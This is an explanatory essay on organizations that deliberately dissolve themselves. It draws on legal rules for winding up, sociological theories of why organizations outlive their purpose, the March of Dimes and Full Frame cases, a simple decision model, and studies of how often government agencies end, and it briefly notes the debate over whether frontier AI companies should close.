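# Organizations that chose to dissolve themselves to serve their founding purpose

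## What it means for an organization to end itself on purpose

Most charities, companies and government offices have no planned end. They continue until the money runs out, another body absorbs them, or someone with power over them shuts them down. A smaller number choose to close when they could have continued, because their founders or leaders judge that closing will serve the organization's purpose better. People who work in charities call this sunsetting or winding down, or spending down when a foundation closes by using up its endowment.

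The Full Frame Initiative, an American charity that advised public agencies and nonprofits on the well-being of the people they serve, had $1.6 million in the bank and plenty of demand for its work in the summer of 2024. That October its board voted to dissolve it, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *Why One Charity Chose to Wind Down While Still Flush With Cash* (2025). The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, by contrast, continued after nearly achieving its founding aim. It raised the money behind the polio vaccine of 1955, took up birth defects within a few years, and still exists as the March of Dimes.

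Katya Fels Smyth, who founded Full Frame, told the Chronicle that "mission and organization are not the same thing". Anyone who closes an organization to serve its purpose must believe something similar.

### What counts, and what only looks similar

Dissolution is the legal end of an organization, after which it exists only to settle its debts and pass on its assets. Self-termination is a narrower term, used here for cases where an organization's own founders, members or governing body decide to close it even though it could have carried on.

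Bankruptcy does not count as ending on purpose, because the organization has no alternative to closing. The same is true of many collapses that never reach a bankruptcy court. Benefits Data Trust, a $30 million charity that helped people claim public benefits, announced in June 2024 that it was closing. Two months later all 300 of its employees were out of work, although the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott had given it an unrestricted $20 million in 2022. In an article for the National Council of Nonprofits, Kate Harris and Kate Piatt-Eckert attribute the closure to finances the charity could not sustain at its size. Its board presumably voted to close, but it hardly had a choice.

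The line is less clear than that example suggests, and Full Frame is close to it. Donations normally made up about 80 percent of its budget, and they had been falling since the pandemic. The budget had shrunk to $3 million from a peak above $4 million, and one of its three executives had just left. Smyth saw four options: collapsing suddenly like Benefits Data Trust, struggling on with fewer staff, merging, or closing in a planned way. The board looked for a merger partner but found no good fit. Full Frame could still have struggled on, so it meets the definition, but its closure doesn't prove that healthy organizations close themselves.

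Practical guides tend to define voluntary closure more broadly. A 2009 article in Nonprofit Quarterly lists a financial crisis as a voluntary reason for closing, along with an achieved mission and a board that has run out of energy, and reserves "involuntary" for cases where state officials force an organization to close. That definition may suit a consultant helping a client, but it is too broad here because it would count many ordinary failures as acts of principle.

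In a merger, the legal body ends but its work continues in another organization. Under the Charity Commission's *How to close a charity*, the official guidance for England and Wales, a merging charity transfers everything it owns and owes to a "receiving charity" before it closes. Even without a plan, others may take over an organization's work, staff or customers after it closes, and they may do the work better or worse. This is called replacement, and whether closing achieves anything depends a good deal on it.

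The decision to end an organization comes from outside when a state suppresses it, and usually also when a hostile legislature abolishes it. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting (CPB) is harder to classify. Congress created it in 1967 to pass federal money to American public radio and television. In the summer of 2025 Congress took back all of its funding, and the corporation began to wind down. On January 5, 2026, its board voted to dissolve it completely instead of keeping it as a shell, as MPR News reported in *Corporation for Public Broadcasting votes itself out of existence* (2026). Its president, Patricia Harrison, said in *CPB Press Release, 1-5-26* (2026) that the alternative was to remain "defunded and vulnerable to additional attacks".

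The board dissolved the corporation after Congress had ended its work. This was not self-termination in the strict sense, because the board could not have continued the work. But it could have kept the corporation as an empty shell, and it chose not to for the sake of the founding purpose. An empty corporation still has a name, a charter and board seats, and whoever gets hold of those later can use them.

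### Reasons for closing, and who decides

Organizations deliberately close because they have achieved their purpose, because that purpose has been compromised, or because they have reached a closing date set in advance.

Completion is the happiest of these. Norris-Tirrell (2017), in *Termination of Nonprofit Organizations*, calls closure after solving the problem "the ultimate measure of success". It requires a purpose that can be finished, which a charity for "well-being" does not have. Harris and Piatt-Eckert's example of a mission met is 13P, a group of thirteen playwrights that set out to stage a single work by every member, so it was clear when the job was done. After the thirteenth production, it published an anthology of the plays and closed. Organizations with a finishable purpose may still continue after achieving it. Searing (2020), in *Life, Death, and Zombies*, compared eight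 small mental-health nonprofits in New York State and found that those whose missions concerned a particular regulation were more likely to close through completion or obsolescence, but also tended to start up again in another form or widen their scope if conditions allowed. Scholars call replacing an old purpose with a new one goal succession.

A purpose is compromised when continuing the organization would work against it. Harris and Piatt-Eckert describe nonprofits whose structure conflicts with their values, and whose harmful assumptions run so deep that starting again is better than reforming. CPB's press release also touches on this ground, giving as one reason that political attacks had made it impossible to operate as the law that created it intended. This ground is the hardest to establish because it requires judging that the organization has become part of the problem, and the people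 best placed to judge that are the ones who have been running it.

Some organizations close at a time their founder or founding document set in advance, so they don't have to judge whether their work is done. The most common example is the limited-life foundation, which plans to spend down (give away its whole endowment, not only the income) and close by a certain date or event. The drawback is that the closing date may have nothing to do with the state of the work.

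Each reason for closing implies a different kind of trigger, the event or finding that should start the closure under the organization's own rules. An outsider can check whether a thirteenth play has been produced or a date in a charter has passed, but can check whether the organization has become harmful only if someone has written down in advance what would count as evidence.

Organizations also differ in who decides to dissolve them. A founder may decide in advance, leaving later trustees to carry out an instruction they did not write and may not like. The governing body may decide at the time, based on the facts it has then, as Full Frame's board did. Or an outside authority may decide under a rule the organization accepted earlier, as when a court or regulator declares that a condition has been met.

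In the strict sense, an organization terminates itself when its founder or governing body, rather than an outside authority, decides to close it even though it could have continued. An organization that volunteers to let an outside authority decide comes close, but it does not make the final decision. Public agencies are further from self-termination. Many have a sunset clause, a rule that ends a body or a law on a set date unless someone acts to renew it, but the legislature writes that clause, whatever the agency's staff think.

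### How the law ends a company, a charity and an agency

A company is the simplest case. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs a large share of big American companies, a majority of the whole board must first resolve that dissolution is advisable. Holders of a majority of all the outstanding voting stock must then vote for it, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Stockholders can dissolve the company without the directors only if every stockholder entitled to vote consents in writing. The resolution may let the board abandon the plan after the stockholders have approved it. The company has to pay its franchise taxes and file a certificate with the state, but no official has to agree that closing is a good idea. A charter can also set an end date, and the company then expires on that day even if its officers don't file the paperwork.

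For at least three years after it dissolves, the company continues to exist so that it can sue, answer suits, sell its property and pay what it owes, but it cannot carry on its business. It must pay creditors first, and it must also provide for claims that nobody has made yet but that will probably arise, looking up to ten years ahead. Whatever remains goes to the stockholders, who put up the capital in return for a claim on that remainder. These dissolution rules do not require the remainder to serve the company's purpose, so its patents and equipment may go to a buyer who will use them for what its directors had wanted to stop.

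A charity has no owners to pay. People gave it money for a purpose, and the state exempted it from tax on the same understanding, so its remaining assets must still serve that purpose after it dissolves. In the United States, the IRS's *Organizational test* requires that a charity's assets be "permanently dedicated to an exempt purpose". Under the regulation quoted in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2024-22* (2024), the assets of a dissolved charity may go to other exempt purposes or to government for a public purpose, or a court may choose an organization that will best carry out the original aims. An organization fails the test if its articles would give the assets to its members or shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Dissolution of Charitable Entities* (2024) explains that officials oversee the process to make sure donations go to their intended use.

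The board or trustees usually vote on whether to dissolve, as do the members if they have voting rights. The required majority varies. Members of a New York nonprofit must approve by two-thirds, according to the Lawyers Alliance's *Dissolving a New York Not-For-Profit Corporation* (2026). For a charitable incorporated organisation, a form of English charity, the Charity Commission asks for 75 percent of the members voting at a general meeting, though members can also agree unanimously without a meeting.

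A charity, unlike a company, may then need outside consent. In New York, the state Attorney General must approve the plan before the charity transfers any charitable assets. The charity then has 270 days to pay its debts and give the rest to charities with similar purposes, before it returns for a second approval. If the Attorney General refuses, the charity can apply to a court, under the statute as FindLaw reproduces it. In California, the Secretary of State will not accept the final certificate without a letter in which the Attorney General waives objections to the proposed distribution, according to the California Attorney General's *Dissolution*. In England and Wales, trustees must tell the regulator that the charity has closed, but they need its consent only in certain cases, such as when the charity's own rules require it.

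These officials chiefly protect the charity's money. OSCR's *Wind up or dissolve the charity* lists the only reasons for which Scotland's charity regulator will refuse consent: the charity lacks the power to dissolve, its governing document does not allow the plan, or some of the assets would go to non-charitable uses. The regulator does not refuse consent because a charity still has useful work to do. A board that wants to close a solvent charity for reasons of principle therefore has a good deal of paperwork to complete but meets little opposition. One real obstacle is permanent endowment, which is property that a charity must keep and not spend. English trustees who hold it generally have to pass it to another charity on the same terms, unless a legal power lets them spend it.

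Closing also leaves duties that outlast the organization, such as pensions, archives and appeals. Meeting them takes money, so an organization has to start closing before it runs out. English trustees must ensure that the accounts are kept for at least six years, and they remain answerable for decisions they made in office. CPB helped fund an archive of public broadcasting and arranged for the University of Maryland to keep CPB's records. Full Frame raised just over $1 million specifically for its wind-down, which paid for finishing work with existing clients in an orderly way and for a plan to carry on its ideas.

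A public agency cannot dissolve itself. Agencies in the United States are "creatures of statute", a Supreme Court phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (2025), and they have only the powers that Congress gives them. The few court decisions on whether the executive may eliminate an agency that Congress established hold that it may not. In 1973 President Nixon asked for no further money for the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran federal grant programs, and the head of the office told grantees to start phasing out. A federal court stopped him, holding that the plan to end the office was unlawful without new legislation because Congress had ordered the programs to continue. The same rule would bind an agency head who sincerely believed the agency's job was done. CPB's directors could vote to dissolve it only because Congress had set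 it up as a private nonprofit corporation.

However, an agency can stop working without being legally abolished. In February 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *USAID Under the Trump Administration* advised that the President could not abolish the US Agency for International Development, the government's main foreign aid body, without authorization from Congress. Five months later, the Secretary of State announced that the agency would officially cease its work on July 1, according to the Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development*.

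### Why the question has reached AI companies

People now ask whether frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models, should close to serve their founding purpose, because some of them began with the stated aim of making a dangerous technology safe. If they cannot, that aim might require them to stop. In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, MichaelDickens (2026) urges one of them ("any one, I don't care which") to close and say publicly that it does not know how to make powerful AI safe. He also disputes the usual reply that someone else would build it instead.

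The precedents are few, and people who write about them chose cases they had already heard of. The United States has no definitive record of which nonprofits have closed, as Searing points out, and researchers do not agree on what counts as the death of one. Duckles, Hager and Galaskiewicz (2005) found that most studies of closure look for the correlates of failure, and that few examine how organizations close. Completed closures are probably overrepresented, because an organization that closes with some ceremony gives interviews and deposits its papers, while a board that discusses the idea for an evening and drops it leaves at most a line in the minutes. Known cases can therefore show that a deliberate closure is possible and how people managed it, but they are a poor guide to how often an organization with the same rules would go through with it.

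## Why organizations tend to outlive their purpose

Sociologists began explaining why organizations drift from their purposes long before anyone studied deliberate closure. Their theories are about party democracy, office routine and the recruiting of members. They wrote about closing only in passing, so much of what their theories imply about it has to be inferred. They also differ over who keeps organizations from closing. Robert Michels pointed to leaders who had come to depend on the organization for their living, and Robert Merton to the habits of trained staff, while later American writers looked at what supporters get from belonging.

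### Leaders who live off the organization

Robert Michels was an active member of the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 (Jacobin, *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy*, 2024). It was the first socialist party in the world to reach a million members, and a small group of officials controlled it despite its commitment to democracy. Michels tried to explain this in a 1911 book, abridged as *Oligarchy* (Michels, 1966). He starts with size, arguing that ten thousand members cannot meet and settle their business in person, so they choose delegates.

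At first the members closely control these delegates. Some early English unions picked theirs by lot or in rotation, and Italian farm workers made a negotiator carry a written authority signed by every member. But the work comes to require legal knowledge and a talent for public speaking, so members can no longer give it to whoever is next in line, and the organization starts to train and pay specialists. The German party had a school for officials in Berlin from 1906. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labor movement, 49 got jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labor.

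A paid official has something to lose. Re-election becomes a habit, and a delegate who has served long enough "ends by regarding that office as his own property". The members could vote him out, but nobody else has the same knowledge, and leaders exploit this by offering to resign. In May 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in the Italian parliament gave up their seats after a quarrel with the party's rank and file over the general strike. Voters re-elected all but three of them.

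Michels called the result the iron law of oligarchy: any large organization ends up under the control of a few. The reference article *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* says that the organization became an end in itself for the party's small elite. Such leaders will not propose closing it, and members who might want to close it cannot force them to. A Jacobin article critical of Michels acknowledges that the party gave workers who became full-time officials social mobility and relative affluence.

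Michels overstated his case, though. The encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* quotes the sociologist Reinhard Bendix, who objected in 1947 that a ruling clique can hold an organization back from success only when people disagree about what success is. The officials of a socialist party can argue for decades that the work is unfinished, but the playwrights of 13P had little to argue about once the thirteenth play had run. Leaders therefore have less freedom to claim that work remains when the purpose has a clear end.

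Oligarchy can also make closing easier, because only the few people who run the organization have to agree to end it. Full Frame's board, for example, did not have to win over a million members. The oligarchy Michels describes is much less of an obstacle when those few are unpaid trustees with careers elsewhere than when they depend on the organization for their living.

### Staff for whom the rules have become the point

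Many people resist closing an organization for reasons other than their salary. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on selfishness. A large office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to be devoted to its rules, and to be safe, it instills more devotion than the work requires. Staff then come to treat the rules as absolute and lose sight of what the rules are for. They apply them even in cases the drafters never imagined, where the habits that usually make the office efficient cause it to fail.

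His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. American officials ruled that Balchen could not yet become a citizen because the expedition had interrupted his five years of continuous residence, even though he had traveled on a ship flying the American flag.

Sociologists call this drift goal displacement, a term that covers any process by which keeping the organization going replaces its founding purpose. Careers reinforce it, because seniority and pensions reward people for conforming, and colleagues who expect to spend their working lives together defend one another. Merton argued that vested interests only partly explain resistance to change, and that pride of craft is perhaps more important.

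Merton did not apply this to closing an organization, but it fairly clearly implies that staff will keep running the procedures after the purpose has gone, and that most will genuinely not notice, so generous severance will not be enough to change their minds. More hopefully, people who follow rules faithfully might also follow a rule to close, provided it was among the rules they learned.

### What supporters get out of belonging

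Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash thought that turning into a self-serving bureaucracy was only one of several things that could happen to a movement's organizations. *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (Garner and Zald, 2012) recalls that their theory began in Zald's 1963 seminar, where the class had discussed how these organizations could also vanish, merge, split or become more radical. Ash, later Garner, was a student in the seminar, and when Zald read her final exam answer, he immediately thought they could turn it into an article.

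In "Social Movement Organizations: Growth, Decay and Change" (1966), Zald and Ash argue that a movement organization depends on outside support, which rises and falls with public feeling about the cause. Organizations compete for this support, and leaders adjust their aims and tactics to keep their share. Public feeling fades after a victory, and whether the organization survives depends on how its founders built it. It is more likely to disappear if its goal was specific, or if other organizations set it up and it never had its own ties to individual supporters. It is less likely to disappear if it tries to change individuals and its members enjoy one another's company. Searing's later finding about nonprofits with a mission tied to one regulation is consistent with the claim about specific goals. Zald and Ash expected Michels's pattern mainly in "becalmed" organizations, which have found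 a secure niche but are neither growing nor close to winning.

*Political Organizations* (1973), by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, argues that people contribute to an organization in return for rewards. These may be material (wages, discounts), solidary (company, status, a good time) or purposive (the satisfaction of serving a cause), a classification Wilson had worked out with Peter Clark twelve years earlier. Contributors leave if the rewards stop, so an executive judges any change partly by its effect on those rewards.

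When an organization that relies on purposive rewards achieves its goal, its members lose their reason to contribute, and it must close or find another cause. A club held together by friendship can change its cause easily because the friends remain, and an organization that pays its members can continue as long as it pays. Most organizations combine these rewards. A campaign's volunteers may serve for the cause while its staff draw salaries. After a victory, the volunteers usually drift away, leaving the staff to prepare the papers for the next board meeting.

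### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

These theories give conflicting predictions for the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis. Its specific goal should have made it likely to close, but it also had a huge following of its own, which should have kept it open.

President Franklin Roosevelt, who had contracted polio himself, created the Foundation in January 1938. Its mission, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission*, was "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against the disease. Basil O'Connor, Roosevelt's former law partner, ran it. Dartmouth Medicine's *The Man in the Middle* describes how O'Connor had learned to raise money at an earlier polio charity through annual balls on the President's birthday, with local postmasters as honorary chairmen and campaign-style buttons and banners. The Foundation collected dimes from millions of people.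 By 1954 it was taking in nearly half of all donations to American health charities, according to PBS's *Polio Crusade*, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than tuberculosis or heart disease.

David Sills, a sociologist at Columbia University's Bureau of Applied Social Research, studied the Foundation in these years. His book *The Volunteers* (1957) draws its evidence from the local chapters, largely from interviews with volunteers about how they had joined, what they did, what they got out of it and how they saw the organization. It says little about headquarters or the laboratories. The physician Thomas Page Anderson, reviewing the book in 1958, called it the first intensive sociological study of an American voluntary organization and said its central concern was how members help shape an organization's character and future.

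Many of the volunteers had no personal experience of polio and had joined because somebody asked them. They valued working with neighbors on something that plainly got results. In Wilson's terms, many of their rewards were solidary, and their purposive rewards did not depend on fighting polio in particular.

In April 1955 a large trial showed that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine worked. The March of Dimes, in its own history, describes the Foundation's preceding 17 years as focused on funding research toward such a vaccine. American polio cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The Foundation still had patients to help and a better vaccine to support, but it had largely achieved its founding purpose.

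Sills devoted his final chapter to what an organization does in that position. He expected the Foundation to find a new goal, because its volunteers had already made it into something more than a polio charity. In 1958, a year after his book appeared, the Foundation turned to birth defects, premature birth and infant mortality instead of ending its fundraising, according to EBSCO's *March of Dimes begins*. Although the book made the Foundation the standard example of goal succession, Sills had only predicted the change and did not observe how the leadership decided on it.

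The argument for the Foundation's decision to take up birth defects instead of closing is that closing would have wasted a capable organization. The Foundation could have given its money to another charity, but it could not easily have handed over a national network of trained volunteers who trusted one another, and that network would probably have dissolved within a year or two. The Foundation also knew how to back medical research until it produced something usable. Birth defects were a serious and neglected problem, and the new program attracted able people, including Virginia Apgar, who devised the standard test of a newborn's condition and joined the staff in 1959.

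Critics can reply that the Foundation already had a fundraising organization and then looked for a way to use it. Its early choice of causes gives this some support. A fundraising photograph that VCU Libraries reproduce carries an appeal to help prevent "birth defects, arthritis, and polio", and arthritis and birth defects seem to have little in common except that both needed money and the Foundation could raise it. If the Foundation had closed, some of that money might have gone to charities that were already fighting diseases that killed more people. Its new purpose of preventing premature birth, unlike the old one, also has no end point, so the question of closing need never come up again.

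The case for the decision seems stronger than the case against it, mainly because closing the organization would have destroyed so much of the network's value. That does not show that the leaders' motives were pure. Leaders who wanted to keep their organization and leaders who wanted to save babies would both have voted for the same program, so the episode is weak evidence of either motive.

Sills's own later standard shows how easily survival becomes the measure of success. In *Voluntary Associations* he compared four organizations that had to adapt to changed circumstances. He counted the Red Cross and the YMCA as successes, and the Woman's Christian Temperance Union and the Townsend movement as failures. The Townsend movement campaigned during the Depression for national old-age pensions, but ended up providing recreation for the elderly and supporting itself through retail sales. The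 consequences listed in his table are mostly changes in membership, size and influence. An organization that achieved its goal and dissolved would have no place in it, although the same article notes that the Sons of Liberty and the Committees of Correspondence dissolved once the American Revolution had achieved their aims, and that historians had yet to analyze them properly.

### An illustration: private stake against purpose

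A small invented example brings these mechanisms together. Let A be the good that an organization's assets would do for its purpose if they went elsewhere, and V the good they do where they are. Closing serves the purpose whenever A is larger than V. But the people who decide also have a private stake, P, in carrying on: salary, standing, friendships, pride in the work. If w is the weight they give to the purpose, they will close only if

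w × (A − V) > P.

Suppose A = 5, V = 2, w = 1 and P = 4. Closing would gain 3 for the purpose, which is less than P, so they carry on.

If the organization honors its pensions and finds new jobs for its staff, P might fall from 4 to 2, and the same people would then vote to close. This help costs money that would otherwise have gone to the purpose, but it can still be worth paying for. If it reduces A from 5 to 4.5, the gain from closing is 2.5, which is still more than 2. Choosing different people can also change the result. If they have w = 2, the left side is 6, and they vote to close even when P is 4.

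Michels's theory is about why P grows. Suppose P is 0 when the founders sign the charter and rises by 1 a year, while A and V stay the same. The deciders would close in the first two years, be indifferent in the third, and refuse from the fourth on, although the facts about the purpose never changed. Merton's theory is partly about V. Staff who are devoted to their routines may honestly believe that V is 4. The gain from closing then looks like 1 to them, so cutting P to 2 would not be enough to make closing seem worthwhile.

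Founders who foresee this have a reason to set a binding rule for closing while P is still near 0. The rule helps only if breaking it later would harm the deciders, for example through a lawsuit, a public scandal or the loss of their seats. If K is that harm, the deciders now close the organization when w × (A − V) + K > P. In the original example, any K above 1 is enough. If the same board can quietly repeal the rule, K is close to 0 and the rule has little effect.

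By the same arithmetic, there is an opposite danger that an organization will close when it ought to continue. Suppose the work has become more valuable than anyone expected by the closing date, so V = 6 while A is still 5. With K = 6, the left side is −1 + 6 = 5, which exceeds the stake of 4, so the deciders close the organization at a loss of 1 to the purpose.

| Situation (w = 1) | A | V | P | K | A − V + K | What they do | Better for the purpose |
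|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | Carry on | Close |
| Smaller stake | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Close | Close |
| Moderate rule | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | Close | Close |
| Strict rule, work now worth more | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | Close | Carry on |
| Rule that matches the stake, work now worth more | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | Carry on | Carry on |

When K equals P, the two cancel, and the deciders close the organization exactly when A exceeds V. Nobody can measure a board's private stake that precisely, and the stake keeps changing, so a real rule will be too weak or too strict. A is also fixed in the model, although replacement by rivals could change it.

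### For and against binding the decision in advance

Founders have less to lose by setting an end date than their successors do. They can also tell donors and staff from the start that the organization will close, so that nobody plans a thirty-year career there. Few boards are good at declaring their own work unnecessary, and a date set in advance spares them from having to do it.

Founders, however, know less than their successors. They have to guess A and V decades ahead, and they may be attached to their own idea of the problem, which gives them a different kind of private stake. A dead founder's instruction is the hardest to evade and also the hardest to correct. Successors who want to override it may have learned something important or may just want to keep their jobs, and they will give the same reasons in either case. A blanket ban on reopening the question stops both kinds of successor.

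Some compromises work better than a fixed closing date. The rule can make closure the default and let the organization continue only if people with no salary or seat at stake agree, which keeps P out of the decision while still taking new facts into account. Founders can also tie closure to an event, but the right event is hard to choose, as the polio case shows. If the Foundation's 1938 charter had ordered it to close once a vaccine worked, it would have shut in 1955, when patients still depended on it and Albert Sabin's oral vaccine, which it was helping to pay for, was unfinished. If the charter had instead named the end of polio's spread in the United States, the Foundation would have kept raising money to fight the disease until 1979, long after cases had become rare.

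## How often organizations end, and how many plan to

In most studies of how often organizations end, between a third and three-quarters of the organizations had ended by the last year of the data. Researchers have mostly counted government agencies and international bodies, because governments publish lists of these. Their results contradict the theories of drift, which predict that organizations will carry on after their purpose has gone, and political scientists' long-held assumption that government offices almost never die. But the lists rarely record who wanted an organization to end, or whether its work was done. When researchers look for causes, they mostly find elections, reorganizations and wars, so the death rates would be much the same if no organization had ever chosen to close itself.

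### Why one study found 27 endings and another 251

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 had disappeared. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports this as 15 percent of the agencies that existed in 1923, while *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports it as 27 out of 421, or 6 percent.

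Both figures can be right if 421 is the number of agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973. Since 27 is 15 percent of 180, there must have been about 180 agencies in 1923, and the other 240 or so came later. Kaufman included these later agencies only if they still existed in 1973, so none of them could have counted as an ending. The 15 percent is therefore the better figure.

Even that is probably too low. Kaufman compared lists of agencies from two dates, so, as Lewis points out, he missed every agency that opened and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. He also looked only at agencies inside the cabinet departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Many of his agencies did the core work of the state, which governments seldom give up. Boin and colleagues quote Kaufman's admission that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

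Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory, which has an appendix of agencies that no longer exist. Leaving out advisory, educational and research bodies, he found 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives this as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's report on his study.

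Other papers have repeated the error. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017) give the 62 percent figure in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, a review of twelve studies. Boin and colleagues write that fewer than 40 percent of the agencies survived, but the correct figure is 41 percent. They also describe the 426 agencies as ones that existed in 1946, when they were created after that year.

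The two studies also differ over what counts as an ending. Kaufman counted an agency as dead only when the boundary around its group of people disappeared, according to *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?* by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions had all changed, even when much of its staff carried on. Many of his endings are of this less complete kind, because Congress rarely gives up a power. When it abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it set up a new board to do the remaining work. The Bureau of Mines, which Congress abolished the same year, ended more completely, with most of its functions stopping and more than 1,200 people losing their jobs.

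The shares of organizations that ended are hard to compare when one study covers fifty years and another twenty. Kuipers and colleagues therefore divide each share by the length of the study, which gives 1.2 percent a year for Lewis's agencies. This understates the risk, because most of those agencies existed for only part of the period. Lewis's data contain one entry for each agency in each year it existed, or 6,550 agency-years. Dividing the 251 endings by that total gives a risk of 3.8 percent a year. The same calculation for Kaufman's 1923 agencies gives about 0.3 percent.

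| Agencies | Number | Ended | Share | Risk per year of existence | What counted as an ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, existing in 1923, checked in 1973 | about 180 | 27 | 15% | about 0.3% | The group's boundary disappears |
| US, created 1946–1997 | 426 | 251 | 59% | 3.8% | Abolition, or a change of name, place and functions together |
| US, created 1933–1936, followed to 2007 | 63 | 47 | 75% | 2.5% | Abolition, merger or split |
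| British, over 23 years | 153 | 109 | 71% | at least 3.1% | The agency's governance structure ends |

The third row comes from Boin and colleagues' study of the agencies of President Franklin Roosevelt's first term. The fourth comes from *The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2016), which defines endings so broadly that Kuipers and colleagues suspect its count is too high.

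Across the twelve studies in that review, the share of agencies that ended ranges from 37 to 75 percent. Some of the researchers counted even a change of name as an ending. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic security service in 1998, the staff kept doing the same work, but a researcher interested in political control could record an ending and a new beginning. Such counts are nearly useless for judging whether organizations can dissolve themselves. The stricter studies are better for this, and they also find that endings are common.

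### What ends an agency

Lewis studied agencies' hazard rate, which is their risk of ending in a given year if they have lasted until then. He found that the risk was about 67 percent higher when the president's party differed from that of the president in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress as when the parties shared power. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those based on an executive order, which a later president can revoke.

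The agencies most at risk were those created when one party controlled the whole government and later faced with a government controlled entirely by the other. Lewis puts the increase in risk at 236 percent. Effects in this kind of model multiply, so the coefficients he prints suggest a larger increase, to nearly five times the risk. He estimates that such agencies were about 20 percent less likely to last ten years.

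Agencies designed to be temporary are the closest in these data to organizations with a planned end. Lewis's example is the Resolution Trust Corporation, which had a single task and a limited time to do it. He estimates a coefficient of 1.30 for temporary agencies, which means their risk of being terminated is about 3.7 times that of otherwise similar permanent agencies. Planning an end therefore seems to make it come sooner. However, the model doesn't separate agencies that closed on schedule from those that Congress abolished early, and some temporary agencies may survive despite the higher risk.

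Boin and colleagues found that 11 of the 63 agencies from Roosevelt's first term had a sunset clause. These lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 years for the rest. That is still a long time for an emergency body with an end date, and some of the 11 probably lasted decades past theirs. The kind of work an agency did seems to have mattered more than the clause. Eight of the agencies provided relief, which is needed less once an emergency passes, and they lasted only 8.1 years on average, against 31.3 for the others. But eight is a small number, and agencies created by executive or departmental order were about as short-lived, so the two groups may overlap.

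A change of party also does not explain most of the endings among Roosevelt's agencies. Democrats held both the presidency and Congress when 83 percent of the endings took place, and more than half of the agencies were gone within 12 years, before Republicans controlled either. The party that created the agencies usually closed them too, which is closer to self-termination than abolition by opponents would be, although the staff still did not make the decision.

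The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested this using a corrected version of Lewis's data. They excluded temporary agencies. Of the 398 that remained, 227 (57 percent) had ended. They argue that politicians learn how an agency is doing mainly from rare events, such as scandals and disasters. Abolishing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so politicians wait until enough bad news has built up. The risk of abolition should therefore start near zero, rise to a single peak, and then fall as the surviving agencies come to look reliable.

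The data mostly fit. An agency's risk of ending peaked about five years after its creation and then declined. The risk rose again at 28 years, but few agencies lasted that long, so the second rise may mean little. Elections could also explain the early peak, since an agency's first protectors tend to leave office after a few years. Carpenter and Lewis allowed for changes of party and still found that the risk rose before it fell.

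They also found that politicians abolished fewer agencies when the budget deficit was high, although politicians nearly always say they are closing agencies to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance, move the remaining programs and buy off the agency's supporters. A charity's board faces a smaller version of this problem, since it has to pay for its remaining duties out of whatever money is left.

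In Britain, performance apparently did not predict which agencies politicians closed. It should have if they were closing agencies because they had done their work or had done it badly. James and colleagues found that ministers often abolished agencies their predecessors had created, even ones that were meeting their targets, and did so more when media attention was high. The replacements performed no better.

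Changing its purpose doesn't seem to protect an agency much either. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis survived by taking up birth defects, and many scholars assume that public bodies survive in the same way. Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues tested this on 142 independent US agencies and found that changes in how an agency thought about its goals made no significant difference to its survival.

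Van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining the survival of public organizations*, studied the same 142 agencies, of which 68 still existed at the end of 2011. They cite later work suggesting that an agency that changes in anticipation of new laws may even shorten its life. Their own explanation is crowding, which predicts how many agencies will end but not which ones. A federal budget can support only so many agencies, so beyond a certain number each new one makes the others more likely to be ended.

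None of the thirteen factors that Kuipers and colleagues compare across the twelve studies records whether an agency had finished its job. The factors concern age, legal design, type of work, politics and money. Kuipers and colleagues do mention that an organization may become obsolete because it has accomplished its mission, and give the example of a Western organization fighting polio. The studies that tested for old age mostly found that it made survival more likely. This is only weak evidence against completion as a common cause of endings, because an old agency may have a job that never finishes.

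### International organizations

States create international organizations by treaty. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 of them founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. By 2015, 218 (39 percent) had ended, at an average age of 23, although many scholars had expected such organizations to last because they are so hard to set up. About half of the 218 ended within twenty years of founding. Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015.

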